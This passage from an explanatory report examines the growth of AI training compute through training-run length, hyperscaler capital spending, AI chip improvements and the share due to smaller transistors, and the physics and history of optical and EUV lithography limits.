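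The model's assumptions are also unrealistic, though most of the errors make its limit too long. In the model, chips are worthless once training ends, but their owner can actually use them for the next model or rent them out, which makes it cheaper to buy many chips and train quickly. Hardware upgrades instead lengthen the best run, because a developer that can add new chips during training has less reason to wait for them before starting. In a case added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues let budgets rise and allowed upgrades but kept the algorithm fixed. With the growth rates of 2022, the best length was 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months without upgrades.

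The limit has held up better than the theory behind it. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months. In reply to the criticism, Epoch AI agreed that developers mainly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. It still expected runs to last about a year at most. Competition is a simpler reason to expect the same limit, because a model that took two years to train would face rivals built with methods developed during those two years.

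Once training runs stop getting longer, growth would slow from 5x a year to 3.6x unless something replaced the factor of 1.4 that longer runs contributed. The doubling time would then lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, either by building larger clusters or by spreading one run across several. To make up the whole difference, they would have to increase the number of chips per run by about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x, which would add to the demand for chips.

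### Investment in data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from large cloud companies, or hyperscalers. The best guide to those companies' investment is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that the combined capex of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew 70% a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. On the same trend they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), more than $1 trillion in 2027. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, within 1% of the projection.

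The companies' own plans are close to the trend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts for the year, leaving out Oracle:

| Company | 2026 capex, as forecast in January | As forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
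| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Capital spending is growing much faster than the cash these businesses generate, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the quarter.

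Much of this money is not spent on chips. Google said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Many of the chips that are bought are used to run finished models, recommend videos and advertisements, or serve cloud customers. Even so, 70% more spending each year and 1.49x better price-performance should together increase the computing power sold by about 2.5x a year. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024.

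Training compute for frontier models has grown by about twice as large a factor each year as the total computing power of the world's AI chips. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that difference. The remaining factor, also about 1.4 a year, implies that the largest runs have used a growing share of the world's AI chips.

The leading developers' budgets fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing 1.7x. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their computing power can keep growing faster than chip production until they use all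 of the world's AI compute.

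## How much of the improvement in AI chips came from smaller transistors?

Faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018, and smaller transistors for only part of that quarter. Between 2012 and 2024, shrinking transistors made Nvidia's AI chips about three times as energy-efficient and allowed about ten times as many transistors to fit in the same area. The chips' top advertised speed rose about 5,000-fold over the same years, mostly because engineers redesigned them for neural networks and switched to number formats with fewer bits.

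### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies are defective. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip and observed that this number was doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, and the cost of each component to fall by 90% within five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the forecast extended a line through five data points. It held up well, but in 1975 Moore slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, now known as Moore's law.

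Moore's law concerns the number of transistors. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors were also faster. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches *k* times as fast. Each switch takes energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, and since both capacitance and voltage fall by a factor of *k*, the energy falls by a factor of *k*<sup>3</sup>. The same area now holds *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors, each switching *k* times as often, so the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before. With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and can do 2.8 times as much work on the same power.

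This stopped working around 2005. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers must lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, and each reduction of about 0.1 volts increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Manufacturers therefore stopped cutting supply voltages at around one volt. The table shows the effect of shrinking by a factor *k* before and after that point.

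| | Voltage falls too (Dennard scaling) | Voltage and clock speed stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × *k*<sup>2</sup> | × *k*<sup>2</sup> |
| Energy per switch | ÷ *k*<sup>3</sup> | ÷ *k* |
| Clock speed | × *k* | unchanged |
| Heat per mm² | unchanged | × *k* |

Transistors kept shrinking, but packing more of them together now made chips hotter. Raising the clock speed would have added to the heat, so clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second.

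### Chips designed for neural networks

When clock speeds stopped rising, engineers used the extra transistors to do more work at once. Ordinary processors gained several cores. GPUs, which had to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, already had hundreds of simple ones. GPUs suited neural networks because most of the multiplications in a layer do not depend on each other.

Early GPUs still spent most of their energy on overhead rather than arithmetic. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist at the Hot Chips conference, gives figures for an older 45 nm process. Fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it needs, took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers took 1.5 picojoules, so overhead used about 95% of the energy.

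Nvidia addressed this in 2017 with the Tensor Core, which multiplies two small matrices and adds a third with a single instruction. That instruction covers 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is still about 30, so each multiply-add uses about 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5. Google had already taken a similar approach with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The first version, in use from 2015, had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that passed numbers directly from one to the next.

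Changes in design can make a chip much faster without smaller transistors. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the first chip with Tensor Cores, had almost the same number of transistors per square millimetre as its predecessor, the P100, according to figures from the hardware news site Wccftech. It was nearly six times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Its die was a third larger, so the gain per unit of area was about 4.4x.

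The other large change was the switch to shorter numbers. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other, so the energy it uses grows with the square of the numbers' length. In Dally's figures, multiplying 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules and multiplying 8-bit integers took 0.2. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less time to move. They are less precise, but neural networks tolerate rounding well. Nvidia's datacentre GPUs worked mainly with 32-bit numbers in 2012. The company added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024.

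### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In his 2023 talk, Dally divided a decade of progress among these changes by comparing the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, the first widely sold version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16x | 32x |
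| Instructions that do more work | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

Smaller transistors account for about 13% of the gain in both columns, measured in orders of magnitude. The trend is known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* traces the name to the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

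The total overstates the improvement in training speed because it compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 and includes sparsity, which ordinary training does not use. An H100 training on 16-bit numbers is about 250 times as fast as a K20X.

The small factor for transistors depends on Dally's choice to measure the gain in performance per watt, as Dally (2026) explained in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. From "28 nm" to "4 nm", the spacing of the metal wires, which Dally considers the measurement that matters, shrank slightly less than threefold, rather than the sevenfold implied by the names. With voltages fixed, a threefold shrink should cut the energy per operation about threefold, which matches Dally's figure. Under Dennard scaling, it would have cut the energy 27-fold.

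A threefold shrink should also fit about nine times as many transistors into the same area. Transistor density actually rose 7.6x from the K20X to the H100, and about 10x from the K20X to the B200. Performance per watt is the right measure if heat limits a chip. If area is the limit, the right measure is density, and using it raises smaller transistors' share of the 5,000-fold gain from 13% to about 27%.

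The contributions of other factors are equally hard to measure. Dally counts the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers as a 16x gain, based on the energy saved. But the speed of a finished chip usually only doubles each time the length of the numbers halves, which would make the gain 4x. The benefit of shorter numbers also depends on how much overhead there is. In the 45 nm figures, switching a single multiply-add from 32 bits to 16 saves only about 9% of the energy, because the 30 picojoules of overhead stay the same. Shorter numbers became valuable once Tensor Cores had cut that overhead, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two.

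The energy figures in the 2024 slides also suggest that the factors are rough. In the slides, energy efficiency improves 1,250x, a quarter of the gain in speed, because the chips' power use roughly quadrupled. But the four factors that save energy multiply to 2,400x, so together they are too high by about a factor of two.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) also found a slower trend in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, using data on 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They criticised Huang's law, one version of which implies growth of 138% a year, for using a handful of chips and mixing number lengths. At 16 bits and without sparsity, they found that speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. This figure still includes one change of precision, because they used 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before Nvidia supported 16-bit arithmetic.

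By either count, smaller transistors account for a small part of the growth in training compute. A threefold gain over 12 years is 1.1x a year, and a tenfold gain is 1.2x. Measured in orders of magnitude, these rates are 6% to 13% of the 4.2x annual growth in the largest models' training compute since 2018.

### Four generations at equal precision

Comparing recent chips at the same number length separates shrinking from the other changes. The speeds below are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

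| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 4N (5 nm family) | 4NP (5 nm family) | 3 nm |
| Silicon area, mm² | 826 | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | – |
| Trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | about 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Million transistors per mm² | 66 | 98 | about 130 | about 210 |
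| Trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

The areas and transistor counts of the two older chips come from Wccftech, and the A100's speed and power come from slides Dally presented to the ACM, a computing society. NVIDIA describes Rubin as two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives the area of each die as around 800 mm². The B200 has the same layout, and its power rating comes from Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*. The B200's 16-bit speed is one-eighth of the 20,000 trillion operations per second that Dally gives for 4-bit numbers with sparsity.

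Rubin is nearly 13 times as fast as the A100. It has 3.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre and 1.9 times the area, and each transistor contributes about twice as much arithmetic. Measured in orders of magnitude, smaller transistors therefore account for almost half of the gain, a much larger share than in Dally's breakdown. Some of the increase in density may come from a different mix of circuits, since the B200 is about a third denser than the H100 even though it is made on a version of the same process.

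Better design doubled the 16-bit arithmetic per transistor between the A100 and the H100, but it has not improved since (last row of the table). The fourfold increase in 16-bit arithmetic from the H100 to Rubin came entirely from having more transistors, roughly half from density and half from the second die.

Power use rose too. The B200 is eight times as fast as the A100 but uses 2.5 times the power, so its performance per watt is 3.2 times as high. For Rubin, the closest comparison is between whole data centres. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of the chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including its share of the site's other equipment. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B used about 1,700 watts per H100. Nvidia's figure assumes software that runs the chips at energy-efficient settings, so they may not reach their full rated speed at that power.

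Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 on 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit ones. Nvidia says each Tensor Core now handles twice as much data per clock cycle, and Rubin has 1.4 times as many of the processing blocks that contain Tensor Cores. If the doubling applied to 16-bit numbers, Rubin would be at least 2.8 times as fast as the B200 on them at the same clock speed, so Nvidia appears to have reserved it for shorter numbers. In 4-bit training, Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed. A factor of almost nine of that increase comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

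### Why shrinking pays less than it did

For decades, a new process node made each transistor cheaper as well as smaller. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* notes that the latest nodes no longer bring the usual savings. Khan and Mann of Georgetown University estimated in *AI Chips* (2020) that TSMC charged about $2,900 for a 28 nm wafer, $4,000 at 16 nm, $9,300 at 7 nm and $17,000 at 5 nm. Divided by the number of transistors Nvidia fitted on a wafer at each node, these prices give a cost per billion transistors, before losses to defects, of about $3.20 at 28 nm, $2.20 at 16 nm, $2.00 at 7 nm and $2.40 at 5 nm.

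The wafer prices come from a model, and a node normally gets cheaper as it matures, so the rise at 5 nm may not have lasted. But a fall in costs of about a third over three nodes is much smaller than the tenfold fall in five years that Moore forecast. Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the B200, so its transistors are cheaper only if a 3 nm wafer costs less than 1.6 times as much as the B200's.

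Newer manufacturing processes also don't always shrink the memory on a processor die. Chips keep data they need immediately in SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors for each bit. According to figures TSMC presented in 2022, an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5 nm process and N3E, its main 3 nm process, while logic circuits became about 1.6 times as dense. If SRAM fills half of a die, shrinking only the other half by that much reduces the total area by 19%. Designers can lessen the effect by giving more of an AI chip's area to arithmetic, but the chip then has to fetch more data from slower memory outside the die.

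*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also finds that each node brings smaller gains than the last, so progress depends increasingly on circuit design and on packages that join several dies. Dally expects diminishing returns from future manufacturing processes too. He is a chip designer, so his view is unsurprising, but the costs and memory sizes also support it.

### Which gains can continue

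Nvidia has halved the length of numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so using it already requires workarounds. In Nvidia's format, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true length to 4.5 bits per number. Software also cuts off the few most extreme values, so that the 16 levels fall where most of the numbers are. Dally estimates that choosing the cut-off well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

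Dally thinks that chips can go well below 4 bits, and points out that an efficient code can store a value in less than one bit on average. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider a continued fall in the number of bits implausible for physical and practical reasons. Compact storage would reduce the data that a chip has to move, but the chip would still have to decode the values before multiplying them. The energy that could be saved on arithmetic is also shrinking. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator that Dally described in 2023, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and most of the rest went on storing and moving data. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would have slightly less than doubled the accelerator's efficiency.

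The remaining gains from more powerful instructions are even smaller. Overhead is down to about 11% of the energy of the arithmetic, according to Dally's 2026 talk, so removing all of it would make a chip at most 11% faster on the same power. Sparsity has more room for improvement. Nvidia's existing method skips two of every four weights, and Rubin can also skip some of the intermediate values a model calculates while it runs. Dally hopes to skip more of both, but this will help training only if developers can learn to train sparse models without losing accuracy.

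If these sources stop producing gains, chipmakers will depend more on adding transistors, as they already do for 16-bit calculations. They can do this by shrinking transistors further or by using more silicon. Single dies are already close to their maximum size, but a package can hold several. However, HWCooling reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems.

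Adding a second die doubled the speed of what Nvidia sells as one GPU, but also doubled the wafer area that lithography machines have to print for it. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per square millimetre rose about 6.6-fold, half as much as speed per GPU. When wafers are scarce, the gain per square millimetre determines how much computing power the industry can produce.

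## How does the wavelength of light limit what can be printed?

In a single exposure, no lithography machine can print lines finer than a quarter of the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture of its optics. This limit is about 36 nm for the best DUV machines, 10 nm for standard EUV machines and 6 nm for High-NA EUV. Factories need multi-patterning to print finer lines.

### The Rayleigh formula

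The standard test of a lithography machine is a row of closely packed parallel lines, like the wires that connect transistors. The distance from the start of one line to the start of the next is the pitch. If the lines and the gaps are equally wide, that width is half the pitch, and

**smallest half-pitch = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ NA**

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. It is the sine of the angle between the middle of the cone and its edge, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. Air and vacuum have an index of about 1, so NA cannot exceed 1 in either. The factor k<sub>1</sub> covers everything else, including the direction of the light, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist.

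The limit comes from diffraction. A mask with fine, regular lines splits light into separate beams. One goes straight through, and others leave at an angle on either side. The sine of that angle is the wavelength divided by the pitch (the distance from one line to the next), so finer lines send the side beams out at wider angles. The optics have to collect at least two beams to print lines, because the pattern forms where beams meet on the wafer, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others. A single beam would light the wafer evenly.

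*Depth of Focus*, part of a field guide to lithography, covers the simplest case, in which light hits the mask head-on. The straight beam passes through the centre of the lens, and the nearest side beams just reach its edge when the wavelength divided by the pitch equals NA. The smallest half-pitch is then half the wavelength divided by NA, so k<sub>1</sub> is 0.5.

Engineers can halve this by tilting the light. The straight beam then enters at one edge of the lens and a side beam at the opposite edge, so the two can be twice as far apart. That gives a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.25, the physical limit according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*. With any finer pattern, only one beam gets through and the image disappears, however good the lens, mask and resist are.

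For 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35, the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 35.7 nm. The table lists this limit for three kinds of machine, along with the finest half-pitch each can print in one exposure.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 | Finest in one exposure | k<sub>1</sub> reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
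| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The 38 nm figure comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* and requires light from two opposite sides, which suits lines that all run in one direction. With light from four sides, the same machine reaches 40 nm. The 8 nm figure comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. EUV machines stay further above their limit than DUV machines do, and factories leave some extra margin. On TSMC's 5 nm process, the most tightly packed wires have a half-pitch of about 14 nm.

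The formula limits how closely lines can be spaced, but *Depth of Focus* points out that an isolated line has no hard minimum width, although its width becomes difficult to control as it gets thinner. Multi-patterning exploits this by printing every second line in one exposure and the lines in between in another. The formula still limits each exposure, but the finished pattern has half the pitch. TSMC used 193 nm light in this way for its first 7 nm process, where the wires have a half-pitch of 20 nm. In principle, two exposures lower the 36 nm limit to 18 nm and four lower it to 9 nm, if the machine can align them to within a few nanometres.

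### From blue light to deep ultraviolet

Chipmakers have used five wavelengths in volume production since the 1970s. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives the feature sizes for the first four, which are the smallest eventually printed with each wavelength.

| Wavelength | Light source | Smallest features |
|---|---|---|
| 436 nm ("g-line") | Mercury lamp | 1,000 nm |
| 365 nm ("i-line") | Mercury lamp | 220 nm |
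| 248 nm | Krypton-fluoride laser | 80 nm |
| 193 nm | Argon-fluoride laser | 38 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | Tin plasma | 13 nm, or 8 nm with High-NA |

From 365 nm onwards, machines could print features smaller than the wavelength of their light. Before EUV, shorter wavelengths contributed less to progress than higher NA or lower k<sub>1</sub>. According to *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994), machines in the late 1970s used 436 nm light with an NA of about 0.167 and a k<sub>1</sub> of about 1, so they could print features of 2,600 nm. A modern 193 nm machine can print features of 38 nm, almost 70 times smaller. The wavelength fell by a factor of 2.3, NA rose by a factor of 8.1 and k<sub>1</sub> fell by a factor of 3.8. Measured in orders of magnitude, half of the gain came from NA and only about a fifth from wavelength.

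Wider lenses raised NA, and several techniques lowered k<sub>1</sub>. Engineers tilt the light, distort the shapes on the mask so that they print correctly on the wafer, and make parts of the mask shift the light's phase so that light from neighbouring features cancels more sharply at their edges. Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k<sub>1</sub>.

### Why predictions of the end failed

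For decades, experts expected optical lithography, which prints with visible or ultraviolet light, to give way to X-rays or electron beams. Henderson, drawing on interviews with more than 100 people in the industry, found that forecasters had confidently predicted the end of optical lithography from 1977 onwards. They put its limit at about 1,400 nm and expected a successor before 1990.

These forecasts used the Rayleigh formula correctly but put the wrong numbers into it. They assumed that k<sub>1</sub> would stay at 1, that NA could not rise above about 0.167, and that lenses could not use wavelengths much below 240 nm. (Henderson calls 240 nm the i-line, but the i-line is 365 nm.) The figure for NA came partly from depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

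**depth of focus = k<sub>2</sub> × wavelength ÷ NA<sup>2</sup>**

Henderson takes k<sub>2</sub> as 0.5. Around 1980, chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k<sub>1</sub> at 1, that requires 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA<sup>2</sup> to equal 3 × wavelength ÷ NA. The wavelength cancels out, which gives an NA of 0.167.

The factor of three reflected what factories could manage at the time and had no basis in physics. As factories learned to hold wafers flatter and focus more precisely, they could work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, which allowed an NA of 0.5. The machines of the 1970s also formed images with curved mirrors, which made a higher NA very difficult. Newer machines used glass lenses, which the Japanese camera makers Nikon and Canon improved much faster than expected.

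The predicted end of optical lithography kept moving. Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (1991) predicted that features much below 250 nm would probably need soft X-rays. Henderson's article reported a newer consensus in 1994 that the limit was about 200 nm, and implied that optical lithography would no longer be used for the most advanced chips within three or four years. In a trade magazine, Resor recalled a later industry roadmap in which optical lithography ended before features shrank to 100 nm.

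Meanwhile, the alternatives had to print smaller and smaller features to compete. Designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print about 100 nm to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on the technology. X-ray lithography needed a particle accelerator as its light source, and its masks had to be the same size as the finished pattern, which made them very hard to produce. Optical masks can be several times larger because the lens shrinks the image. According to MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano*, 120 industry experts voted on successors in the late 1990s and ranked EUV first, an electron-beam method second and X-rays third.

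### The abandoned 157 nm step and the wait for EUV

The industry planned to move from 193 nm to 157 nm light in 2007, according to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003). Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at such short wavelengths, so manufacturers turned to crystals of calcium fluoride, which were scarce and expensive. Levinson (2003) noted in a talk that the crystals also expand 38 times as much per degree of warming as fused silica, the usual glass. Intel dropped 157 nm in May 2003 and said it would use 193 nm light for its 2007 chips, even though toolmakers had invested heavily in 157 nm.

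Immersion lithography let chipmakers keep using 193 nm light instead of moving to 157 nm. The machine keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, so NA can exceed 1, and it eventually reached 1.35. At that NA, the smallest half-pitch a 193 nm machine can print in one exposure is 36 nm. A 157 nm machine working in air could not have printed below 39 nm in one exposure, even with a perfect lens, because its NA could not exceed 1.

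Forecasters had been too pessimistic about EUV's predecessors, but they expected EUV itself too early. InternetNews' *Intel Puts Chipmaking Technique on the Fast Track* reported that Intel wanted EUV in volume production by 2009, while the industry's roadmap put it in 2013. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had once predicted 2006. The first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Until then, immersion and multi-patterning kept 193 nm machines at the leading edge.

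Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's account of the project, attributes much of the delay to the light source. The optics had looked like the biggest obstacle, but the German company ZEISS showed fairly early that it could make them. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the source in the company's 2010 machine produced one watt of EUV light, and ASML didn't reach the 250 watts that chipmakers needed to print wafers at a reasonable cost until 2018. Chipmakers also had to develop new masks, resists and design software. High-NA EUV is running late too. In 2022, Hofman expected volume production in 2025, but Intel has since said that its first manufacturing process to use the machines will come in 2027–2028, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*.

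### How an EUV machine works

No lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML makes it from molten tin. A generator shoots droplets about 25 microns across, a third of the width of a human hair, through a near-vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A much stronger pulse then turns the tin into a plasma about 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun, and the plasma gives off a burst of EUV light. ASML's latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second.

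Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Many materials release gas in a vacuum, and this gas can contaminate the mirrors.

An ordinary polished surface would reflect almost none of the light. ZEISS coats its mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and every boundary between layers reflects a little light. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength, so light reflected one pair deeper travels about one extra wavelength and comes back in step with the rest. The reflections add up to as much as 70% of the incoming light.

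Most of the extreme ultraviolet light is lost as it reflects off a series of mirrors. If each of six mirrors reflects 70% of the light that hits it, about 12% gets through. An engineer at the software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that each mirror absorbs about 40%, which would leave less than 5% after six mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on top in a light-absorbing material. More light is lost there and at the mirrors that direct light onto it, so the source has to be powerful for enough light to reach the wafer.

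EUV improved resolution by about a factor of three, from 38 nm to 13 nm, even though the wavelength fell by a factor of 14. The gain was smaller because k<sub>1</sub> was slightly higher and NA fell from 1.35 to 0.33. NA fell because curved mirrors cannot easily collect as wide a cone of light as lenses, and a liquid would absorb EUV light.

High-NA machines recover part of the difference with larger mirrors. The projection optics alone weigh about 12 tonnes, according to ZEISS. The wider cone of light causes a problem at the mask, which reflects well only when light arrives within about 11 degrees of head-on. If the optics shrank the pattern by the usual factor of four, some of the light would arrive at about 18 degrees, where the mask reflects poorly. ASML and ZEISS solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which narrows the range of angles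 at the mask.

A mask of standard size then covers only half the usual area on the wafer, 26 by 16.5 mm instead of 26 by 33. The machine needs twice as many exposures to fill a wafer, and ASML has made the moving parts faster to compensate. The smaller area matters especially for AI chips, which use large dies. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's Rubin covers about 800 mm², almost twice the 429 mm² that a High-NA machine can expose at once. To print a layer of such a chip with High-NA, a chipmaker would have to join two exposures precisely in the middle of each die, or the designer would have to use smaller dies.

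### What gets harder as features shrink

Raising NA reduces depth of focus faster than it improves resolution. With k<sub>2</sub> at 0.5, the formula gives a depth of focus of 62 nm for standard EUV and 22 nm for High-NA, a reduction of nearly two-thirds for features about 40% smaller. These values are approximate because the formula holds best at low NA. The resist has to be thinner to stay in focus. An engineer at the materials company Brewer Science told Semiconductor Engineering that thinner films of the usual resist give less contrast and rougher edges.

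A more serious problem is that light arrives as individual photons. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so an EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, and the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. ASML rates its High-NA machines at a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, or 34 photons per square nanometre. A square with 8 nm sides therefore receives about 2,200 photons, and if the resist absorbs a fifth of them, it absorbs about 435. Photons land at random, so the number absorbed varies from one square to the next by about its square root, here 21, or 5%. With 193 nm light at the same dose, the variation would be 1.3%.

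Usually this variation only makes edges slightly rough, but occasionally too many or too few photons land in one spot and cause a defect. *EUV lithography sailing along the stochastic cliffs*, from the Belgian research centre imec, lists these defects: tiny bridges between neighbouring lines, broken lines, and contact holes that are missing or merge together. Even very rare failures matter because a chip has so many features. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, so a fault that affected one transistor in a billion would occur more than 300 times in every chip.

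More light reduces the variation, but it takes longer to deliver. To keep photon noise constant, the dose has to rise with the inverse cube of the pitch, according to SemiWiki's *Stochastic Effects Blur the Resolution Limit of EUV Lithography*. By that rule, going from a half-pitch of 13 nm to 8 nm takes 4.3 times the dose, and each exposure takes correspondingly longer unless the light source becomes more powerful. ASML says High-NA machines produce 40% more contrast than standard ones, so chipmakers can use a lower dose. This should help with patterns that both kinds of machine can print, but it is less clear whether the extra contrast makes up for the shortage of photons at 8 nm, which standard machines cannot print in one exposure.

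The resist also blurs the pattern. An EUV photon changes the resist indirectly, by knocking loose an electron, which frees others. These electrons spread the photon's energy over many molecules. SemiWiki's *How Secondary Electrons Worsen EUV Stochastics* argues that they add randomness as well as blur, so a higher dose brings diminishing returns. In the most common resists, each absorbed photon also releases a little acid, which drifts through the film and changes molecules further away. Metal-oxide resists avoid the acid but are prone to random defects, according to SPIE's *Advanced lithography brings material challenges and solutions*. Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that resist molecules are now an appreciable fraction of the size of the features.

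These effects explain why EUV factories stay well above the Rayleigh limit. *Stochastics* (Mack, 2025) describes a "resolution gap" between what chipmakers can print in the laboratory and what they can mass-produce, and puts its cost at billions of dollars. Mack's company, Fractilia, sells tools for measuring this kind of variation, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But IBM researcher Gabor makes a similar assessment in a 2026 talk, *Beyond High-NA EUV*, which describes random variation as increasingly the dominant limit on manufacturing, ahead of nominal resolution.

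### Limits of physics and limits of cost

Physics fixes both the minimum k<sub>1</sub> of 0.25 for a single exposure and the energy of a photon. Chipmakers can work around these limits with extra exposures or a higher dose, but both take machine time, so each machine prints fewer wafers. A larger mask could restore the full field that High-NA halves, but mask makers would have to pay for new equipment to produce it. Resist blur depends on chemistry that may still improve, though no resist can form a feature smaller than its own molecules.

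The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust limits based on what factories can do at the time. They are weaker evidence that lithography can keep improving as it has, because it is now much closer to the limit the formula sets. In the late 1970s, machines printed 2,600 nm features with 436 nm light. At the theoretical limits of k<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 and NA = 1, the same light could have printed 109 nm features, 24 times finer. High-NA EUV prints 8 nm features, and the same limits would allow 3.4 nm, only 2.4 times finer. Going further in a single exposure would require a shorter wavelength.

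## How much further can transistors shrink?

Transistors are still getting smaller, but more slowly than before. From 2018 to 2023, TSMC increased the number of logic transistors it could fit into a square millimetre by about 19% a year. Its published plans imply about 7% a year from 2023 to 2029. Lithography is only part of the reason, because EUV machines could already print transistors' gates much closer together than they are.

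### Node names and real dimensions

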